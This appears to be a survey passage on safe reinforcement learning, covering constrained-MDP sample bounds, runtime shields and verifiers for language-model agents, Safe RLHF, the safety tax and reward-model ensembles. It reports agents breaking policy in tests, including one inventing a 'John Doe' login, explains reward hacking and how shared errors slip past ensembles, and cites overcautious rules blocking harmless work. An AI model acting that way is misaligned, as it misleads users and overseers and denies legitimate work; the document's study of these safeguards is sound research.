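Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action, so the agent doesn't have to explore. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. The reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1. The table leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

| Goal | Samples that are enough | Samples that the hardest problems require |
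|---|---|---|
| No constraint | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | The same |
| Relaxed feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | The same |
| Strict feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | The same |

Learning with a constraint is therefore no harder than learning without one if the designer accepts small violations. Strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by 1 / ((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, this factor is 100.

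The algorithm samples every action in every state equally often and estimates the transition probabilities. It then loosens the budget slightly for the relaxed goal or tightens it for the strict one, and solves the estimated CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier. Before each run, the final policy randomly picks one of the policies found during solving, which avoids the problem of a multiplier that keeps switching between two routes.

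*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier upper bound for the relaxed goal, which grew with the square of the number of states. It also showed that extra constraints require few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. For 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives 28% more samples for 100 constraints than for one.

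### Why a narrow margin costs data

To be sure of meeting the budget, an agent has to aim below it by more than its estimation error. If the safest policy is only just within the budget, the agent has little room to do this.

Suppose a robot can choose between two routes with returns of 15 and 10, and its chance of a fall must not exceed 2%. The routes' respective risks of a fall are 3% and 1% in one environment, and 2.1% and 1.9% in another. The best policy in both environments is to take each route half the time, for an average return of 12.5. The last column shows roughly how many trips it takes to measure a 2% risk to within the given error, where the error is two standard errors.

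| Risks | ζ | Estimation error | Risk the robot aims for | Return | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 points | 1.8% | 12 | 20,000 |
| 2.1% and 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.2 points | 1.8% | No policy qualifies | 20,000 |
| 2.1% and 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.02 points | 1.98% | 12 | 2 million |

If the margin is one tenth as wide, the robot needs estimates ten times as precise to get the same return. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips, so the robot needs a hundred times as many trips.

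The relaxed goal avoids this. If the designer accepts a risk of up to 2.4%, the robot can plan with a budget of 2.2%. The best mixture still fits the budget if the risk estimates are 0.2 percentage points too high, and the true risk is at most 2.4% if they are 0.2 points too low. About 20,000 trips are then enough in either environment.

### Learning in episodes

Without a simulator, the agent has to learn from whole episodes. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study this case for episodes of H steps each. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs this many episodes:

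- SAH³ / ε² for relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility

The second number is H²/ζ² times the first. With a horizon of 10 steps, strict feasibility takes 100 times as many episodes if the Slater constant is 1, and 10,000 times as many if it is 0.1.

The factor comes from the safety margin, Δ, by which the algorithm tightens the budget:

1. One way to meet the tighter budget is to follow the best policy on most trips and the safest policy on a share Δ/ζ of them. This lowers the expected cost by at least Δ.
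2. The return falls by at most HΔ/ζ, because every return lies between 0 and H.
3. To keep this loss below ε/2, Δ can be at most ζε / (2H).

With H = 10 and ζ = 1, the margin is ε/20. For the relaxed goal, the algorithm instead loosens the budget by ε/2, ten times as much. The strict goal therefore requires estimates about ten times as precise, which takes about a hundred times the data.

Both formulas are upper bounds. The relaxed one matches a proven lower bound for learning in episodes without a constraint, so it can't be improved much. For the strict one, Liu, Li and Yang take the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues and replace 1/(1 − γ) with H. They argue that learning from episodes can't be easier than learning with a simulator, because a simulator can also generate episodes. The argument is sound, but they don't separately prove the lower bound for episodes of fixed length.

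*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) finds the same dependence on ζ for agents that run indefinitely and maximise their average reward per step. Strict feasibility again multiplies the upper bound by 1/ζ², and the lower bounds show that this factor is unavoidable.

### How far the worst case is from the ledge

These factors apply to the hardest problems. On the ledge, with ζ = 0.02 and H = 10, the formula gives a factor of 250,000. It allows for each percentage point of safety margin reducing the return by 100 points, but on the ledge the reduction is only 1 point. The robot can therefore use a margin 100 times as wide, which lowers the factor to about 25.

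The relaxed goal can also be too weak to be useful, because the same ε limits both the loss of return and the excess cost. Rewards on the ledge range from −1 to 19, so a loss of 1 point is 0.05 on the theory's scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, a relaxed policy may fall on up to 7% of trips, and a robot that always takes the ledge meets the relaxed goal. Limiting falls to 2.5% would require ε = 0.005 and 100 times as many episodes. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ, but they use a single ε in their bounds.

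### Safety in every training episode

Strict feasibility applies only to the final policy, so it allows violations during training. Liu, Li and Yang's final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all training episodes, so only their average cost has to be within budget. In the earlier multiplier example, a mixture of the five repeating rounds would count as strictly feasible, even though each round that used the ledge had a 5% risk.

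Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when researchers add up violations across episodes, a saving in one episode can cancel an excess in another. Some researchers therefore add up only the excesses. A stricter requirement is that no episode's policy exceeds the budget.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, meet this last requirement with high probability. Their agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost, c⁰, is below the budget. Before each episode it does the following:

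1. It calculates a pessimistic cost for the known policy from the data so far.
2. If this cost is at least halfway from c⁰ to the budget, the agent runs the known policy again.
3. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget and runs the one with the highest optimistic return.

In the ledge example, the robot repeats the detour until its pessimistic estimate of the detour's risk is below 1%. It can then try the ledge on about 1% of trips, because even if every one of those trips ended in a fall, the expected fall rate would stay within the 2% limit. As its estimate of the ledge's risk improves, the share of trips on which it can take the ledge rises towards 40%.

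The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the agent can test an unknown policy on a small share of trips. This lets it get past the kind of gap that stopped safe-set expansion on the footbridge, where the robot had to keep every crossing within the sway limit.

The agent's total loss of return over K episodes grows no faster than

H³ √(S³AK) / (d − c⁰)

plus a term that hardly depends on K. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, but more slowly if the known policy is only just within budget.

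Liu, Zhou and colleagues also analyse an agent that knows c⁰ but not the policy that achieves it. This agent breaks the constraint in early episodes, but its cumulative excess cost stays below a fixed limit however long it trains. Its loss of return has the same leading term as that of an agent that knows the safe policy. By these bounds, knowing a safe policy prevents the early violations but doesn't make learning substantially faster.

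Yu and colleagues' method also keeps every episode within budget, and its bound on the loss is smaller by a factor of √(SH), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. With 20 states and 10 steps, it needs 1/200 as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

Both bounds still divide by the safety margin. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that all existing algorithms of this kind have this dependence, and that nobody knows whether it is necessary. If an algorithm could avoid it, a mixture of its training policies would be strictly feasible after fewer episodes than the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues seems to allow. This would conflict with that bound unless knowing a safe policy reduces the number of episodes needed.

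### What the bounds imply for shields

A shield built from a correct model removes the need for the extra samples that strict feasibility requires. Oh and colleagues showed that an agent behind a perfect filter is learning in an ordinary MDP, so the sample bounds for unconstrained learning apply.

An agent without such a model can't get the same guarantee from samples alone. If the budget is zero, even a safe policy has no margin, so ζ is 0 and the number of samples given by the strict formula becomes infinite. This fits the earlier point that no number of safe walks can prove a fall impossible.

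The margin matters similarly for shields learned from data with a risk limit above zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on lost return that depends on κ, the gap between the risk limit and the safest policy's risk, which corresponds to the Slater constant. Once the model is fairly accurate, halving κ requires about four times as many samples for the same bound.

Many shields also enforce a limit at every step, which differs from a budget for a whole episode. Kitamura and colleagues consider per-step limits too conservative for some tasks. For example, a drone may briefly use a lot of energy as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

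### What the bounds imply for neural networks

We can learn little about deep reinforcement learning from these numbers, because all the formulas that contain S assume that the agent can keep separate statistics for every state. Even a camera image of 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible states.

The constants can be very large even in small problems. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' bound, one of the few with explicit constants, gives about 257 billion samples for relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 in the problem with 20 states and one constraint. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm uses even wider margins, so in a problem of that size the robot would have to walk the detour more than a trillion times before it first tried the ledge. By comparison, the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section reaches 1% after about 300 safe trips.

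Some theorists replace the table with a linear model. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm keeps every episode within budget, and its bound depends on the number of features describing a state and action, not the number of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the relaxed and strict goals to the same kind of problem. Both results require the right features to be known in advance, whereas a deep network must learn them. The proofs also require the algorithm to solve its estimated problem almost perfectly, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

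However, the reason for the extra samples isn't specific to tabular methods, so a deep agent also needs a gap between the safest policy's safety cost and the budget. A designer can estimate this gap before training by measuring the safety cost of the safest available policy. If that cost is nearly as high as the budget, a safer backup policy may reduce the data needed more than a better learning algorithm would.

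## How the three techniques are applied to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model writes a tool call, a command such as "cancel reservation 123". Other software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

Developers usually add a shield to a language model after training, so the shield doesn't affect how fast the model learns. They apply reward penalties during training, mostly to the model's written answers. Uncertainty-aware planners lack a reliable model of everything a customer, a website or a company database might do.

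### Rules for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For a payment assistant, the trigger could be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient is not a family member, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. AgentSpec intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks the rules that the call triggers. If a rule's condition is true, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user for confirmation, run a fixed replacement action or have the model reconsider. It is therefore a post-shield that uses hand-written conditions instead of a winning region.

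In one test, an agent was told to write and run risky code. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged 17% of them harmless and let those run.

In a second test, the rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous instruction, while its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took a few milliseconds, so the rules added little running time. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested. Rules written by a language model were cruder. One banned all pouring to prevent spills, which also stopped the robot from watering plants.

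*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the process. A language model extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When a web agent proposes an action, a second agent looks up the relevant rules, uses search tools and other models to decide which of their conditions hold, and runs code to check the action against the rules. Some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many harmless actions. Each rule therefore has a learned weight, and the shield permits an action if the action's weighted safety score is high enough compared with the score for not acting.

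On the researchers' own benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs, and took more than 30 seconds per run. When it supervised a live agent on the code-hosting site GitLab, the share of successful tasks that complied with the site's policies rose from 23% to 51%, so almost half of the successes still broke a rule.

### What the classical guarantee loses

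A classical shield computes in advance which states leave the agent a way to stay safe. A rule that checks only the next tool call doesn't look ahead, so it can permit a step that makes a later violation unavoidable. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a rule reacts only at the ten-minute mark and the robot is five minutes away by then, the robot can't get back in time.

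Without a model of the environment, there is also no proof that a permitted action always exists or that the shield's assessment of the situation is correct. A rule may depend on an earlier email or web page, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker can write into such records. The shield guarantees only that the agent never executes a call flagged as forbidden under the rules.

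*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the lookahead by modelling the procedure the agent has to follow. It translates a company manual into temporal logic and builds a game in which the agent picks tool calls and the environment picks their results. For example, a travel manual might require the agent to check the distance before booking, forbid flights under 500 km, and require a confirmed booking before the agent finishes. The shield blocks any call that breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and suggests a call that would make progress.

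Language models translate the manual without a proof of correctness, and the game is only as accurate as their translation. Another language model turns free-text results, such as a description of a distance, into the categories the game uses.

MENTOR can send the agent a message explaining why it blocked a call. It can also mask words that would lead only to forbidden calls, by setting their probability to zero. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, messages raised this rate from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Masking helped the weaker Llama 3.1 where the model failed to act on the messages.

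Other systems formalize different parts of the check. *VeriGuard* (2025) proves that a policy's code meets its specification before using the code to block actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks the order of tool calls as the model writes them.

### Blocking and task completion

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the model checked each proposed action and could reject it. This verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. With the verifier, for instance, the larger model completed 21.5% of the shop tasks, but only 0.6% of them without a violation.

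The most common violation was inventing an identifier. When one customer declined to give personal details, the agent logged in as "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the system accepted it. A proposal went through anyway after three rejections, but the agent almost never reached that limit. The verifier must therefore have approved many violations, so the 94% can't cover every violation.

Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely agents recovered after a block, with rates from 21% down to almost zero. But across the runs with a verifier, agents completed only 21.3% of tasks even when no block or software error occurred, and 18.7% when there were blocks but no software errors. Most failures therefore seem to reflect the agents' limited ability. The extra planning and checking had a clearer effect on computation, multiplying the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 2.0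 to 2.8.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to continue after a tool call is blocked. The agent first writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. A theorem prover then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it follows the policy. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without checking whether the customer has already flown. During execution, a monitor checks each call again, and if it blocks one, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

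The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files, documents and command-line tools.

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no guard | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without a violation, no guard | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed without a violation, AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Completed without a violation, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
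| Cost per task, no guard | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

Soteria raised total completions on the airline and retail customer-service tasks but lowered them on Toolathlon, from 30.2% to 18.6%. Without Soteria, the agent broke rules in many of the Toolathlon tasks it completed. Running costs rose on the customer-service tasks because the agent made a new plan after every customer message.

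Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, but the same formulas defined both what the monitor blocked and what counted as a violation. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The absence of violations therefore shows that the monitor enforced its formulas, but the formulas may not capture the whole policy. The guarantee for plans also holds only if the tools behave as described.

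*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can raise an agent's task success by stopping a wrong change to the data that the agent could not have repaired later. But shields also interrupt harmless work. In an experiment with a small Llama model, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) counted 4.6 refusals per harmless episode, compared with 2.4 per episode containing an attack. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that the general-purpose rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

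### A separate model for harm

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score may be inadequate when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore uses two models. The reward model r learns from judgements of helpfulness. The cost model c learns from judgements of which answer is more harmful, and from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, training pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The language model then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d, which amounts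 to learning from

r − λ(c − d)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the average cost is too high. Another term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The limit applies to the average cost, so safe answers, which have negative costs, can offset unsafe ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is unsafe. The constraint also doesn't cover harms that the cost model doesn't detect.

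Later methods change parts of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also process images.

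Safe RLHF requires extra harm labels and a second model during training, but no additional checks once the language model is in use. Balancing reward and cost during generation moves part of this overhead to running time.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It used supervised training on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, so the results don't directly test Safe RLHF or any other penalty. The DirectRefusal examples contained a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contained longer reasoning.

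The table shows s1.1-32B's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and the share of harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points.

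A model can refuse a harmful question and still solve a mathematics problem, so the safety requirement itself should barely lower scores on these benchmarks. The loss is probably due to the training method. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable in this sequence of training steps.

Results for two other models also suggest that the choice of examples matters. On GPQA, the science benchmark, SafeChain reduced the accuracy of a DeepSeek model by only 1 point, perhaps because a related model had generated the examples. But the share of its answers that were harmful also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain reduced the accuracy of the other model, LIMO32B, by 8 points without making it safer.

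The cost fell on final performance, since the training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability that safety training causes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that build safety examples from a reasoning model's own output, and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

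*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, so reasoning ability and safety can go together. This doesn't refute the safety tax, because comparing different models doesn't measure how much accuracy each one lost in safety training.

### Reward models that disagree

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, producing answers that score highly but people would not prefer. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles a planner exploiting errors in a learned model of the environment, and one remedy is again an ensemble. Several reward models score each answer, and training uses either their lowest score or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

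Suppose the penalty is half the variance of five scores:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Variance | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 8, 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Exploits errors in three models | 14, 13, 4, 12, 2 | 9 | 24.8 | −3.4 |
| Exploits an error in all five | 12, 12, 13, 12, 11 | 12 | 0.4 | 11.8 |

The penalty rejects the second answer, which would beat the sound one if only the average counted. It has no effect on the third, because all five models make the same mistake.

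*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for using ensembles of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text) generalised better than those whose members differed only in later training.

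Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network and differ only in their final layers or in small added sets of weights. In one comparison it cites, the added weights worked better against reward hacking. But the more the members share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes, as in the robot model Singh studied.

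Most of the extra computation is in training, which requires several reward models. Using the ensemble to choose among finished answers also adds to running time. In principle, disagreement among the models could reduce the amount of training data needed by showing which answers people should label next. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which choosing examples this way did no better than choosing at random.

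### Predicting an agent's future risk

ProbGuard is a partial counterpart to planning with an uncertain model. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each situation follows another in recorded runs and uses these counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent or stops it.

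In simulated household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent kept 80% of its original task completion. The strictest version, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds, so the main drawbacks were lower task performance and the work of collecting the recorded runs.

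ProbGuard uses a single estimate of the risk and doesn't compare alternative plans or lower their scores where its model is uncertain. A separate theorem gives the number of observations needed to trust that estimate. In driving tests with a conventional driving system, ProbGuard learned from 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the theorem requires. It still gave warnings before every violation, some of them less than a second ahead.

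The model also describes how one agent tends to behave, so after an update to the language model, the old counts may no longer predict the agent's risk. The developer would then need to record new runs.
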